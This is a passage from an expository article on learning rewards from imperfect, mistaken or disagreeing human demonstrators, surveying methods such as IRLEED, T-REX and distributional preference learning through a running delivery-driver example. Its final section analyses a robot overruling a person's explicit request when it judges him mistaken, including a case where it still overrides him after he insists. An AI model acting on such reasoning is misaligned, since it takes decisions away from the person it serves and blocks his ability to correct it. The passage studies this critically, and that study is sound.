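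A more careful calculation gives a maximum difference of 3.1 per policy, where the standard lemma gives 4.5. No general bound can be lower, because the difference reaches 3.1 when a state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever and someone wrongly believes that each step carries a 5% risk of falling into a state that gives no reward. The first state is worth 10, but this person thinks it is worth only 6.9. Doubling the difference as before limits an expert's loss to 6.2, which is better than the standard lemma's 9 but still most of the range. The improvement disappears for very small errors, so *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites the result as a reason not to expect much from further analysis of the lemma. To get a limit of 1 out of 10, the expert would have to misplace no more than about 0.6% of the probability, whereas Driver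 One misplaces 40%.

These bounds are loose because they allow for the worst possible reward, under which every error in the expert's probabilities shifts weight between the best future and the worst. Most errors matter less. If the learner knows that the states an action could lead to never differ in value by more than D, then by the same argument the expert's loss is at most γδD/(1 − γ). With D = 10 this is 9 again, but with D = 1 it is 0.9, which is small enough to be useful. The learner therefore needs to know something about how much the possible outcomes differ in value to get a useful limit, as it did when it misjudged what the expert believed.

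## What if nobody knows how skilled each expert is?

Demonstrations often come with each expert's identity but not their skill level, so the learner can't set an upper limit on how large each expert's mistakes are. It can instead try to estimate both the experts' skill levels and their shared goal from the demonstrations, by comparing the experts with one another.

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, did this for a learner that only wants to copy good behaviour. Their method, ILEED, assumes that there is one good policy π*, which expert i follows with probability ρᵢ. Otherwise the expert picks one of the |A| actions at random:

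πᵢ(a|s) = ρᵢ π*(a|s) + (1 − ρᵢ)/|A|

The learner chooses the π* and the skill levels ρᵢ that make the recorded actions most likely. Dawid and Skene used the same idea in 1979, before IRL existed, to estimate the error rates of several observers without knowing the right answers.

In one test, ten simulated experts crossed a grid with obstacles, and nine of them moved almost entirely at random. ILEED's policy scored 0.91 out of 1, while plain copying scored 0.18. Skill can also vary from state to state. When three experts had each mastered one of three tasks and were nearly random at the others, the best of them averaged 0.44, while ILEED's policy averaged 0.70. The gains were smaller on recordings of six real people operating a robot arm, where ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time on average, compared with 61.6% for the best competing method.

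Even unlimited data may not be enough to distinguish an expert's skill from the expert's ideal policy. Driver One takes the shortcut on 73% of trips. He could be perfectly following a policy that takes it 73% of the time, or he could have a skill of 0.46 and an ideal policy that takes it every time. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the learner can rule out such alternatives if it is given the skills each state requires and the states have enough of these skills in common. Lowering the estimate of an expert's skill in one state then also changes the estimate in others.

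### Accuracy and precision

ILEED treats every mistake as random, so it cannot model an expert who is consistently wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) introduces IRLEED, a method that can model such experts and infers a reward as well as a policy. It gives each expert two parameters. The first, a tilt εᵢ(s,a), describes the expert's *accuracy*. It is the difference between the reward the expert acts on and the shared reward r, so a perfectly accurate expert has a tilt of zero. The second, *precision* βᵢ, measures how consistently the expert picks the actions that look better under the tilted reward, and is the inverse of the temperature in the soft-optimal rule, βᵢ = 1/λᵢ.

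The tilt can represent a false belief, because a false belief affects behaviour in the same way as adding the belief error to the reward. Drivers One and Two both have a precision of 1, but Driver One has a tilt of 4 towards the shortcut and Driver Two has a tilt of 2. If all the tilts are zero, IRLEED reduces to ILEED when the learner ignores where actions lead, and to maximum entropy IRL when every precision is 1.

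The learner starts with a guess at the shared reward, the tilts and the precisions. For each expert, it works out how someone with the current parameters would behave, and how often this simulated expert would encounter each feature of the task, such as a particular square on a grid. It subtracts these frequencies from the real expert's, which gives a difference Dᵢ, and then makes three adjustments:

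- It moves the shared reward in the direction of Σ βᵢDᵢ, so precise experts count for more.
- It moves each expert's tilt in the direction of βᵢDᵢ.
- It raises an expert's precision if the real expert earns more than the simulated one under r + εᵢ, and lowers it if the real expert earns less.

It repeats this until the estimates settle.

The first adjustment is the sum of the adjustments to the tilts. Once the tilts account for every expert's behaviour, all the differences are zero and the shared reward stops changing, whatever its value. The learner could set the shared reward to zero and explain each expert entirely by a private tilt. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true reward is among those that fit best, but they acknowledge that others fit equally well and that they can't guarantee recovering the true one. They therefore penalise large tilts when they use neural networks. In their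 grid experiments, the learner fits the shared reward first and adjusts the rest afterwards, which presumably has a similar effect.

A penalty on tilts favours a shared reward in the middle of the rewards that the experts' behaviour suggests. On the clinic run, suppose the learner knows that a delivery is worth 10 and that both drivers have a precision of 1. Driver One behaves like a well-informed driver with a detour cost of 6, and Driver Two like one with a cost of 4. The sum of the squared tilts is smallest when the shared cost is 5 and the tilts are +1 and −1, but the true cost is 2 and the true tilts are +4 and +2. The learner gets the difference between the drivers right but misses the optimism they share. It would infer the same cost by fitting a single reward to all the trips.

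### How well does IRLEED work?

In their grid experiments, Beliaev and Pedarsani drew each expert's tilt independently from a distribution with an average of zero, which suits the penalty. For each of 121 combinations of accuracy and precision, five simulated experts provided 40 journeys each. IRLEED's policies did 30.3% better on average than those of maximum entropy IRL, and the advantage was largest when the experts were precise but inaccurate. In one example, the experts went to one corner of the grid too often. Maximum entropy IRL overvalued that corner, while IRLEED largely removed the bias.

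They then tested the learners on two control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, with three simulated experts for each task. None of the learners could practise in the environment. They built this version of IRLEED on an IRL method called inverse soft-Q learning. The table shows the learnt policy's score as a multiple of the best expert's.

| Task and experts | Average expert | ILEED | Inverse soft-Q learning | IRLEED |
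|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole, inaccurate and imprecise | 0.58 | 1.38 | 0.96 | 1.56 |
| Pole, inaccurate but precise | 0.64 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Lander, inaccurate and imprecise | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.34 |
| Lander, inaccurate but precise | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.14 |

A learner can apparently outperform every expert it watched if the experts make different mistakes. But these scores measure policies, not the inferred reward, which Beliaev and Pedarsani examined only on the grid. In the control tasks, they also applied the tilts directly to action values instead of to the reward.

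The test with human data is less informative about skill. It combined recordings of people and of a simulated expert playing two Atari games, and IRLEED scored 17% higher than inverse soft-Q learning on the mixture. The people were better players than the simulated expert, but their recordings were hard to learn from because the colours and frame rate didn't match the learner's version of the game. In Space Invaders, the people averaged 1,801 points, the simulated expert 1,285 and IRLEED 910.

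### Learning from which demonstration is better

Another approach is to ask which demonstrations are better instead of how good each expert is. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced T-REX, which learns a reward from a ranking. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of two demonstrations, the method assumes that the probability of B ranking above A is

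exp(R(B)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

and looks for the reward that makes the given ranking most likely. A reward that is the same everywhere satisfies every limit on the experts' mistakes, but it can't explain why one demonstration ranks above another of the same length.

A learner that infers why some demonstrations are better than others can extrapolate to behaviour that is better than all of them. Brown and colleagues found that this worked when the learnt reward correlated strongly with the true one, including on behaviour much better than the demonstrations. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) presents theoretical conditions for it, and a simple one is easy to derive. If the learnt reward misjudges any policy's total reward by at most e, the policy that it ranks highest is at most 2e worse than the optimal policy. The learner is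 therefore certain to beat the best expert if that expert is more than 2e worse than optimal. This makes bad experts easier to beat, but the learnt reward must still be accurate for behaviour that the learner has never seen.

In eight Atari games, T-REX learnt from 12 demonstrations by partly trained programs, and it beat the best demonstration in seven. It scored 221 in Breakout, where the best demonstration scored 32, but 0 in Hero, where the best demonstration scored 13,235. A high score doesn't always mean the learnt reward is accurate. In Q*bert the learnt reward predicted scores poorly, but the program earned 32,346 points, against the best demonstration's 800, because it happened to find a repeatable way to score by luring an enemy off the edge.

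For these results Brown and colleagues took the ranking from the true scores, which a learner that doesn't know the reward would not have. They also tried other sources:

- Crowd workers watched pairs of videos and picked the better player. Their majority verdicts agreed with the scores in 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five games out of eight.
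- For simulated robots, they ranked the demonstrations by when the program had produced them during training, on the assumption that it was improving. This worked about as well as the true ranking in most cases.

With a simulated hopping robot, T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of pairs.

D-REX, the method in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning*, produces a ranking without anyone's help. According to the *D-REX Project Page*, the learner copies the experts' policy, adds different amounts of random noise to the copy, and labels behaviour with less noise as better. This assumes that noise makes the policy worse. According to *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), that may not hold in complex tasks, but it can fail in very simple ones too. A copy of Driver One loses 2.19 per trip, while a driver who tosses a coin loses 1.5, so noise improves the copy. D-REX would therefore rank the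 behaviours in the wrong order and infer that the shortcut is the better road. It would get the order right for Driver Two, who loses 0.81. Beliaev and colleagues found a similar case with a program that sometimes got stuck while unlocking a door. Its score rose from 0.87 to 0.90 when a tenth of its moves were random.

It also matters whether people compare plans or outcomes. If Driver One ranks the roads before setting out, his false belief about closures affects his ranking. If he ranks finished trips, it doesn't, because he no longer has to guess whether the shortcut is open. He values a delivery by the shortcut at 10, a delivery by the detour at 8 and a failure at 0. If he compares finished trips with a temperature of 1, his log-odds of preferring the shortcut delivery to the detour delivery are 2. The learner can then infer that the detour lowers his reward by 2, without knowing what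 he believes about closures.

### Correct data and the wrong reward

Kim and colleagues constructed cases in which both kinds of method infer a badly wrong reward. A learner using limits on the experts' mistakes could recover the right rewards almost exactly from the same data.

The example used against likelihood methods has one state and two actions, the first of which is better. One good expert almost always takes the first action, and several bad experts always take the second. The learner knows who is good, sets each expert's precision in advance, and then chooses the reward that makes all their choices together most likely. Each bad expert adds evidence for the second action, so with enough of them the learner values it more highly, no matter how much precision it assigns the good expert. For example, if it assigns the good expert a precision of 10 and the others a precision of 1, 27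 bad experts are enough to make it value the second action above the first by half the largest possible difference.

With limits on mistakes, the good expert's limit alone excludes any reward that strongly favours the second action, however many bad experts there are.

IRLEED estimates the precisions instead of fixing them, so Kim and colleagues' proof doesn't cover it. But estimating them can make things worse. Suppose there are no tilts, and the learner sees equally many choices from a good expert, who usually picks the first of two actions, and a bad expert, who always picks the second. If the first action is better, the model can explain the bad expert's choices no better than as coin tosses. If the second is better, the same is true of the good expert's choices. The data fit the second case slightly better, because the model can then explain the bad expert's choices perfectly, whereas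 in the first case it can't perfectly explain the good expert's, which include occasional slips. A single bad expert is therefore enough to mislead the learner when the precisions are estimated.

Ranking methods can infer the wrong reward even when the rankings are correct. In an example with three actions, a good expert takes the best action, two mediocre experts nearly always take the second-best, and a bad expert takes the worst. The learner is correctly told that each of the other three experts is better than the bad one. Two of these three comparisons favour the mediocre experts, so the most likely reward function assigns all the reward to the second-best action and none to the best.

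This example relies on an incomplete ranking that doesn't place the good expert above the mediocre ones. Adding those two comparisons would reverse the result and give the whole reward to the best action. T-REX usually has a full ranking, so the likelihood example is more worrying. Both errors occur because the learner adds up the evidence from all the experts and so mistakes what they often do for what they value.

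### When the learner misjudges how rational people are

Many methods set precision to 1 instead of estimating it. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied what happens when this value, which they call the rationality coefficient, is wrong. Skalse and Abate showed that using the wrong precision for a soft-optimal expert only changes the scale of the inferred reward, assuming unlimited data and rewards of any size. But Ghosal and colleagues' learner saw five demonstrations and chose among 1,000 possible rewards.

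Overestimating people's rationality did much more harm than underestimating it. If someone makes a choice that loses an amount x, a learner that assumes precision β gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−βx) under the true reward. Suppose a well-informed driver carelessly takes the shortcut once and loses 3. A learner that assumes a precision of 1 gives this slip a probability of at most about 5%, while one that assumes a precision of 3 gives it at most about 0.01%, which nearly rules out the true reward. Underestimating rationality mostly leaves the learner less certain. If the expert never makes a mistake, the true reward still fits as well as any other at any assumed precision.

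To estimate the coefficient, Ghosal and colleagues gave simulated people known rewards and observed how consistently they pursued them. Using the fitted coefficient led to better inferences when the people were random in their choices, short-sighted, or too concerned with the most intense moments. It didn't help when they were optimists, who, like Driver One, overestimate the probability of good outcomes. Their best-fitting coefficient varied considerably from one reward to another, and when they were very optimistic, no combination of reward and coefficient fitted their behaviour well.

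On the clinic run, calibration makes the estimate of the detour's cost worse. In the week with the escort, the detour costs nothing, and at the true odds the shortcut is worth 5 and the detour 10. Driver One's log-odds of taking the shortcut that week are −1, so a learner that assumes he knows the true odds infers a precision of 0.2. On ordinary days his log-odds are +1, from which the learner estimates a detour cost of 10. With a precision of 1, it would estimate 6.

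The coefficient also affects which kind of question the learner should ask. Ghosal and colleagues found that fairly rational people reveal more through demonstrations than comparisons, while very erratic people reveal more through comparisons, even if they are equally erratic in both tasks. A demonstration can reveal more because the person picks one course of action out of all those possible. But someone who chooses nearly at random among a hundred roads will usually demonstrate one that reveals little about what they want. For a comparison, the learner can pick two roads that distinguish between the rewards it is considering.

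In another test, seven people demonstrated routes on a grid with slippery controls. Fitting the coefficient improved inference from these demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people found easy. The gain was particularly large when the learner could choose whether to ask for a demonstration or a comparison. Seven people are too few to estimate how large such gains would be elsewhere.

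### When most experts share a false belief

Suppose ten drivers make the clinic run equally often, with the same reward and a precision of 1. Nine use the same outdated map and, like Driver One, believe the shortcut is open 90% of the time. The tenth knows the true odds.

If a delivery is known to be worth 10 and all precisions are fixed at 1, IRLEED with a penalty on squared tilts infers a shared detour cost of 5.6, the average of nine 6s and one 2. The nine drivers then have a tilt of 0.4, and the tenth has a tilt of 3.6 in the opposite direction. The tenth driver, who is the only one who knows the road, therefore appears to be the only one who is badly wrong. At a detour cost of 5.6 the shortcut seems better, so the learner takes it and loses 3 per trip.

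ILEED goes further and gives the tenth driver a skill of zero. If the good policy favours the shortcut, ILEED can best fit a driver who nearly always takes the detour by modelling him as equally likely to take either route. It would give more weight to his choices than to those of four drivers with the old map, because his are more consistent, but five such drivers are enough to outweigh him.

ILEED coped with nine incompetent experts on the obstacle grid because they moved at random and so didn't agree on any particular mistake. Agreement is good evidence of skill when experts make their mistakes independently. This may be why ILEED also did well on chess endgames, where it correctly ranked five groups of players by strength without seeing their ratings. Weak players blunder in many different ways, while strong players often find the same good move. Agreement adds little evidence when experts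 share a source of error, as nine drivers do if they all use copies of one map.

A learner can use outcomes to infer differences in skill that the drivers' choices don't reveal. The tenth driver delivers the medicine on 98% of trips and the others on 63%. If the learner has the delivery records and already knows that all ten drivers want the medicine to arrive, it can tell that the tenth is the most skilled.

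## What if the experts want different things?

The delivery records identify the best driver only if all ten drivers want the medicine to arrive. People who behave differently may want different things, but most of the methods so far rely in some way on a shared goal. Recovering a reward from two experts with known beliefs depends on it, for example, and *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* requires every expert to be optimal for the same reward.

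### Different motives or different beliefs?

A learner can allow for different goals by giving each driver a separate one. If it assumes that Drivers One and Two both know the true odds, it infers detour costs of 6 and 4. These explain their trips perfectly, but the true cost is 2 for both drivers, and only their beliefs differ.

The contradiction that revealed this mistake when the drivers shared a goal no longer appears, because each driver now provides one number and has a separate unknown cost that can be set to match it.

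The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose the drivers knew the odds and their costs really were 6 and 4. A learner that attributed their choices to false beliefs and assumed a shared cost of 2 would take the detour for both, and Driver One would lose 1 per trip.

To tell the two explanations apart, the learner needs to see the drivers in a situation where they agree about the odds. If they have the same goal, they will behave alike there.

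| Situation | Shortcut trips if only beliefs differ (both costs are 2) | Shortcut trips if only goals differ (costs are 6 and 4) |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic run today | 73% and 27% | 73% and 27% |
| Both drivers learn the true odds | 5% and 5% | 73% and 27% |
| The council repairs the shortcut, and both know that it never closes | 88% and 88% | Nearly 100% and 98% |

Experts may differ in both beliefs and goals, and the learner can sometimes work out how much each contributes to the difference in their behavior. Once a driver knows the true chance that the shortcut is open, his log-odds of taking it are c − 5, where c is his detour cost. If Driver One's share of shortcut trips fell from 73% to 27% after he learned that chance, his log-odds would be −1 and his detour cost would be 4. His earlier trips would then imply that he used to believe the shortcut was open 70% of the time.

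This works only if he believes the record of closures. Suppose his detour cost is 2, but he half trusts the record and lowers his belief from 0.9 to 0.7. His log-odds are then 7 − 8 = −1, so he also takes the shortcut on 27% of trips. The learner wrongly attributes the effect of his distrust to a dislike of the detour.

### Variations on a common goal

If the experts' goals differ, the learner has to assume something about how they differ. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021) assume that each expert's goal is a random variation on a common one. A reward is a weighted sum of features, such as deliveries and detours. The common goal has weights w*, and expert i has weights w* + ηᵢ, where ηᵢ is noise drawn independently for each expert. Each expert acts optimally for their own weights, and the learner tries to do well under w*.

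They motivate this with an analogy from the philosopher John Rawls. Fluent speakers share a grammar but still make slips when tired or distracted, and people might similarly share moral rules that they follow imperfectly. The analogy fits the mathematics a little awkwardly, since speakers don't intend their slips, whereas these experts do exactly what they want. For the result, though, the learner has to serve only the common goal and can treat everything else as noise.

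The proposed method runs an ordinary IRL algorithm on all the experts' demonstrations together, provided that the algorithm *matches features*. Such an algorithm learns a policy that produces each feature as often, on average, as the experts do, with later occurrences discounted. Two policies that match earn the same reward under any weights, including the unknown w*. The learner therefore does about as well as the *uniform mixture*, a policy that picks an expert at random for each run and behaves as that expert would.

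To come within ε of the uniform mixture, with at most a probability p of failing, it is enough to watch

72 d ln(2/p) / (ε² (1 − γ)²)

experts, where d is the number of features. With ten features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and p = 5%, that is about 266,000 experts, each observed for 44 steps. The total reward in this example can be as high as 32, so a tolerance of 1 is not especially strict. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that the number may be large, but they point to a system for ethical dilemmas that learnt from 1.3 million people.

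This part of the guarantee holds however much the experts' goals differ. But whether the uniform mixture performs well depends on the assumption that they share a common goal. If the noise in each weight is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the mixture falls short of the best policy by at most a constant times dσ on average.

The shortfall does not go away with more experts. Suppose many drivers know the true odds, never make mistakes and value a delivery at 10. Their detour costs average 2, with a standard deviation of 3, and the 16% whose cost exceeds 5 take the shortcut. A learner that matches features takes the shortcut on 16% of its trips and loses 0.48 per trip on average under the common goal.

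Copying what most of the drivers do would work here, but Noothigattu and colleagues prove that no method can be certain to beat the uniform mixture, even with unlimited data. Their example has three options. Option A provides a moderate amount of two good things, while B and C each provide a lot of one and a slightly negative amount of the other. Someone who values the two things equally prefers A. But most people value one more than the other, and those with a strong enough preference choose B or C. For any continuous noise distribution, the amounts can be set so that exactly a third of people choose each option.

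They then add two more features with the options swapped, so that B is best under another common goal. A third of people still choose each option. The learner gets the same data whether A or B is best, so whatever rule it uses, it does no better than the mixture under at least one common goal. This surprised them, and they had spent considerable effort trying to prove the opposite.

The proof relies on a special case. When there is only one decision to make, the learner can often do better than copying the average by looking for the common weights that would produce the observed share of people choosing each option. With normally distributed noise, this is a convex problem, which a program can solve reliably if the options' features are sufficiently independent. This requires the number of features to be at least the number of options minus one. The learner can also check whether another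 common goal, with a different best option, would fit the data equally well.

In a simulation with 500 people and three options, the best option was again a compromise, and a parameter δ controlled how many people chose it. At δ = 0.5, the noise model implies that only about 22% of people would choose it. The compromise did not become the most popular option until δ reached about 1. The new method failed when almost nobody chose the compromise, but it identified the best option every time once δ passed a value well below 1.

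None of this corrects optimism that the drivers share, because the costs they then seem to have do not scatter around the true one.

### Groups with separate goals

Some experts' goals differ too much to be treated as variations on one goal. In *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) give the example of a driver who wants to reach the shops safely one day and is rushing to a meeting the next. Their learner receives unlabelled demonstrations and has to work out which ones share a goal and what each goal is.

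It uses *expectation–maximisation*, a standard method for data with missing labels. The learner picks a number of groups K and starts with a random reward and a random share of the demonstrations for each group. It then repeats two steps:

- For every demonstration i and group j, it calculates the probability that the demonstration came from the group. This is zᵢⱼ = ρⱼ Π πⱼ(a|s) / Z, where ρⱼ is the group's share, πⱼ is the soft-optimal policy for its reward, the product covers all the actions in the demonstration, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.
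- It sets each group's share to the average of these probabilities. It then fits each group's reward by IRL, giving every demonstration a weight equal to its probability of belonging there.

Suppose each demonstration is one driver's week of five trips, and the learner's current estimate is that two equally large groups have detour costs of 6 and 4. The log-odds of taking the shortcut are +1 for drivers in the first group and −1 for drivers in the second. Each shortcut therefore multiplies the odds that the driver belongs to the first group by e, about 2.7, and each detour divides them by e. A week with four shortcuts and one detour gives odds of e³, about 20 to 1, so the learner assigns 95% of that week to the first group.

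Single trips that aren't labeled by expert would not be enough to tell whether the experts want different things. If two equal-sized groups take the shortcut 73% and 27% of the time, their combined trips look the same as those of one group whose members each take it half the time.

For each new person, the learner calculates the probability that they belong to each group, then averages the groups' rewards using those probabilities as weights. For the driver with four shortcuts, this gives a detour cost of 5.9.

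Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested the method on a small grid with 12 demonstrations. One simulated expert avoided puddles and the other ignored them. The learner was set to form five groups and produced two distinct policies and three duplicates. In a driving simulator, a person imitated four kinds of driver, including a "student" who avoided collisions but didn't mind leaving the road. Given part of a student's drive, a learner that had grouped the earlier data drove better by the student's standards than learners that pooled all the data or ignored the earlier data.

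The method fails on the clinic run because all the groups share one transition model. If half the drivers have Driver One's belief and half have Driver Two's, the learner sorts them into the right groups but attributes the difference to their goals. Groups that differ in skill would cause a similar problem.

It can also group people who have little in common, such as Driver One and a driver who knows the odds but really has a detour cost of 6.

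Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, add constraints that all the groups share. Their learner marks a place that no expert visited as forbidden if doing so makes everyone's routes sufficiently more likely. In a grid where one expert liked grass and another liked rocks, it correctly marked the water that neither could cross, but also some ordinary squares that neither had reason to visit. If the threshold for the increase in likelihood is too low, it can mistake a square that the experts merely disliked for a wall. This reverses the error with Driver One, since the learner now attributes a preference to the environment.

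The results give little evidence that grouping helps. The method's error in finding constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods. But in a separate test the error was 0.0267 with a single group and 0.0233 with two, so most of the improvement seems to come from something else. The user also has to choose the number of groups in advance, and the wrong number would either merge different goals into one distorted reward or split a single goal.

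### Different weights on shared aims

Experts may agree on which aims matter but disagree on how much each one matters. In *multi-objective* IRL, the reward for each state and action is a list of numbers, one per aim, and each expert has their own weights for adding them up. For example, a fast driver and a careful driver could both value speed and safety but weight them differently.

In *Learning From Diverse Experts*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) infer such a list of rewards for each expert and penalise differences between the lists. They call the resulting agreement *reward consensus*. The learner then has to explain differences in behaviour mainly by the experts' weights. This lets it combine the shared rewards with weights that nobody demonstrated, for example to drive for someone whose priorities fall between those of the two drivers. If some demonstrations come without their experts'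 weights, a separate neural network estimates the weights from the behaviour.

Multi-objective inverse soft-Q learning outperformed strong competing methods and came close to the experts' own performance when every demonstration was labelled with its expert's weights, meaning how much that expert cared about each aim. It remained competitive when labels were few or noisy. The best results therefore came when the learner was given the weights, which are a large part of what it would normally have to infer.

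Reward consensus can't reveal a false belief on the clinic run. With two aims, delivering the medicine and avoiding the detour, the learner can give Driver One weights of 10 and 6 and Driver Two weights of 10 and 4. These lists count as agreeing perfectly because both give delivery the larger weight.

The learner has a better chance of detecting a false belief in larger tasks. If the task with ten states and four actions has two aims and all the experts are soft-optimal, two experts with different priorities determine, up to reward shaping, every reward that a weighting of those aims could produce. The 30 numbers that describe a third expert's policy must then follow from just two weights. A false belief would usually break this pattern, because the resulting error depends on where the expert thinks each action leads and need not be a combination of the two aims. But the learner penalizes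 disagreement without forbidding it, so it may spread the mismatch over all the experts' rewards instead of reporting it.

*Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues, 2026) shows that a learner that skips the rewards and simply copies every expert can do badly, even when each expert is optimal for their own priorities. Suppose one expert in a corridor always walks to the left exit and another always walks to the right. If the learner has seen both equally often at every point, it turns left or right at random at each step and wanders about.

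If the discount factor is 0.9, each exit is five steps away, and reaching their own exit is worth 1 to each person, then choosing an exit at random and walking straight there gives each person an average reward of 0.30. The copied policy wanders and gives each of them 0.10. It is worse for both people, so it isn't a compromise between them.

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues prove that in some tasks such pooling loses at least a third of the largest possible total on every aim, however much data the learner has. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) reports a similar problem in experiments. Merging two experts' data in different proportions often produced policies that were not *Pareto-optimal*, meaning another policy would have done better on some aim without doing worse on any.

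Their remedy is to produce a separate policy for each expert, pooling the data only in states where no two experts have acted differently. This should help because Pareto-optimal policies tend to have a lot in common. Two of them are neighbours if some weighting of the aims makes both optimal, and neighbours are connected by a series of Pareto-optimal policies, each differing from the last in one state. The data needed from each expert then grows with the number of states where the experts disagree, and only the combined data has to cover all the states. This works only if the experts visit the same states often enough, and Sheebaelhamd and colleagues prove that no method can avoid that condition.

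In three simulated tasks, pooling all the experts' data never reached a Pareto-optimal policy. Learning from each expert separately did, but it needed more data than selective pooling. But the guarantee assumes that every expert is Pareto-optimal, and Driver One is not. The method would treat his preference for the shortcut as a legitimate difference in priorities and preserve it. It would also pool any mistake that all the experts made.

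### One reward for people who disagree

Many learners still fit a single reward to everybody, especially when they learn from comparisons. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what that reward means when people's answers depend on *hidden context*, meaning factors the learner cannot see, such as who is answering, what they know or which aim they have in mind.

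They consider the exponential rule for comparisons that T-REX uses, assuming unlimited data and that every pair of options is compared equally often. They prove that the learnt reward then ranks the options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others.

Suppose 100 people know the road, and the detour cost is 6 for 60 of them and 2 for the other 40. The shortcut is worth 5 to everyone. The detour is worth 4 to the 60 and 8 to the 40, an average of 5.6, so it is the better road on average. But if everyone reliably picks the road they prefer, the shortcut wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher learnt reward.

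The comparisons don't show how strongly the 40 people feel. If the detour were worth only 5.5 to them, they would give the same answers, but the detour's average value would be 4.6 and the shortcut would be better. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that for this reason no method can always recover the average ranking from such comparisons alone. Random errors can help, since people make more of them when they care less. At temperature 1, the 60 would make so many errors that the detour would win 54% of the comparisons.

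The ranking also depends on which other options are on the list. Suppose the learner adds a bicycle courier, which nobody likes best.

| | Shortcut | Detour | Bicycle courier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to each of the 60 people | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Value to each of the 40 people | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Average value | 5 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| Share of comparisons won, without the courier | 60% | 40% | |
| Average share of comparisons won, with the courier | 60% | 70% | 20% |

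The detour now comes first because everyone prefers it to the courier, even though nobody has changed their mind about the two roads. Experts can also gain by lying under this rule. If the 60 claimed to prefer the courier to the detour, the detour's score would fall to 40% and the shortcut would win again.

Borda counts agree with average values if, roughly, the hidden context shifts the value of every option by independent random amounts with the same distribution. This condition resembles the case of the like-minded teachers, but it fails here because the two groups disagree about some options more than others. The average is also not always the better standard. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to a few people with extreme preferences could be dangerous.

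They suggest learning a range of possible values for each option instead of a single number. The spread shows where hidden context matters. They tested this on comparisons of chatbot replies, half judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. When they trained the model on each half alone, the replies accounted for 89% and 77% of the variation in value. When they mixed the halves without labelling which was which, the figure fell to 53%.

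A cautious learner can then score each reply by a value near the bottom of its range. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, an ordinary model scored the harmful reply above a safe one 25% of the time, and the best cautious model did so 13% of the time. The cautious model was 66% accurate at judging helpfulness, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

A wide range of values shows that people disagree, but not whether they disagree about goals or facts. Suppose all 100 people had a detour cost of 2, and 60 of them had the outdated map, which gives the shortcut a 90% chance of being open. Those 60 would value the shortcut at 9 and the detour at 8. They would prefer the shortcut by 1, just as people with a detour cost of 6 do when they know the odds. The shortcut would again win 60% of the comparisons, even though the detour would be better for all 100 people.

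## What follows for AI systems that learn goals from people?

People with an outdated map prefer the shortcut because of what they expect from it, and they would presumably ask an AI system to take it too. If Driver One hands the medicine to a delivery robot and tells it to take the shortcut, but the robot has accurate information that the shortcut is closed half the time, it isn't obvious what would count as doing what he wants.

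### What a mistaken person intends

Driver One's "intent" could mean the action he asks for (the shortcut), the result he expects (a delivery nine times in ten with no detour), or the goal behind his request (a reward of 10 for a delivery and −2 for the detour). These would never conflict if he knew the road. Because he doesn't, he asks for the shortcut, which earns 5 by his own goal when the detour would earn 8, and neither road produces the result he expects.

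The same thing happens in ordinary computer work. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a programmer who gets an error message about a missing package and asks an AI assistant to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment. Reinstalling the package, as the programmer asked, would not fix the error, but switching environments would.

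The argument for acting on Driver One's goal is that he wants the shortcut only as a means to it. If he read the record of closures and believed it, he would choose the detour himself on about 95% of trips. Obeying him loses him 3 per trip because of a mistake he would rather not make. People also don't always resent being overruled. In Reddy and colleagues' Lunar Lander experiment, players felt more in control when the program changed what their buttons did.

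The case against overruling the driver starts with the robot's uncertainty about why he made the request. A driver with a false belief and a detour cost of 2 makes the same request as one who knows the odds and has a detour cost of 6. If the robot takes the detour, it gains 3 for the first driver but loses 1 for the second. A robot that only maximised expected reward would therefore overrule the driver whenever it thought a false belief was more than 25% likely, which is a low threshold for ignoring what someone has said.

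The calculation also leaves out any wish he has to decide for himself. If being overruled lowers his reward by k, the required probability rises to (1 + k)/4, and once k reaches 3, no amount of confidence is enough. The reward a learner infers from road choices gives no information about k.

Telling him about the closures first is usually better than obeying or overruling him. If the two explanations start out equally likely and he still insists on the shortcut after believing the record, the odds are about 15 to 1 that he really dislikes the detour, and the robot should do as he asks. But the robot has to be right that he believed the record. If it assumes that a driver with a false belief would only half trust the record and lower his estimate from 0.9 to 0.7, then even after he insists, it calculates a 27% chance that he is mistaken and still narrowly overrules him. If a system can attribute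 every objection to a lingering false belief, people lose their main way of correcting it.

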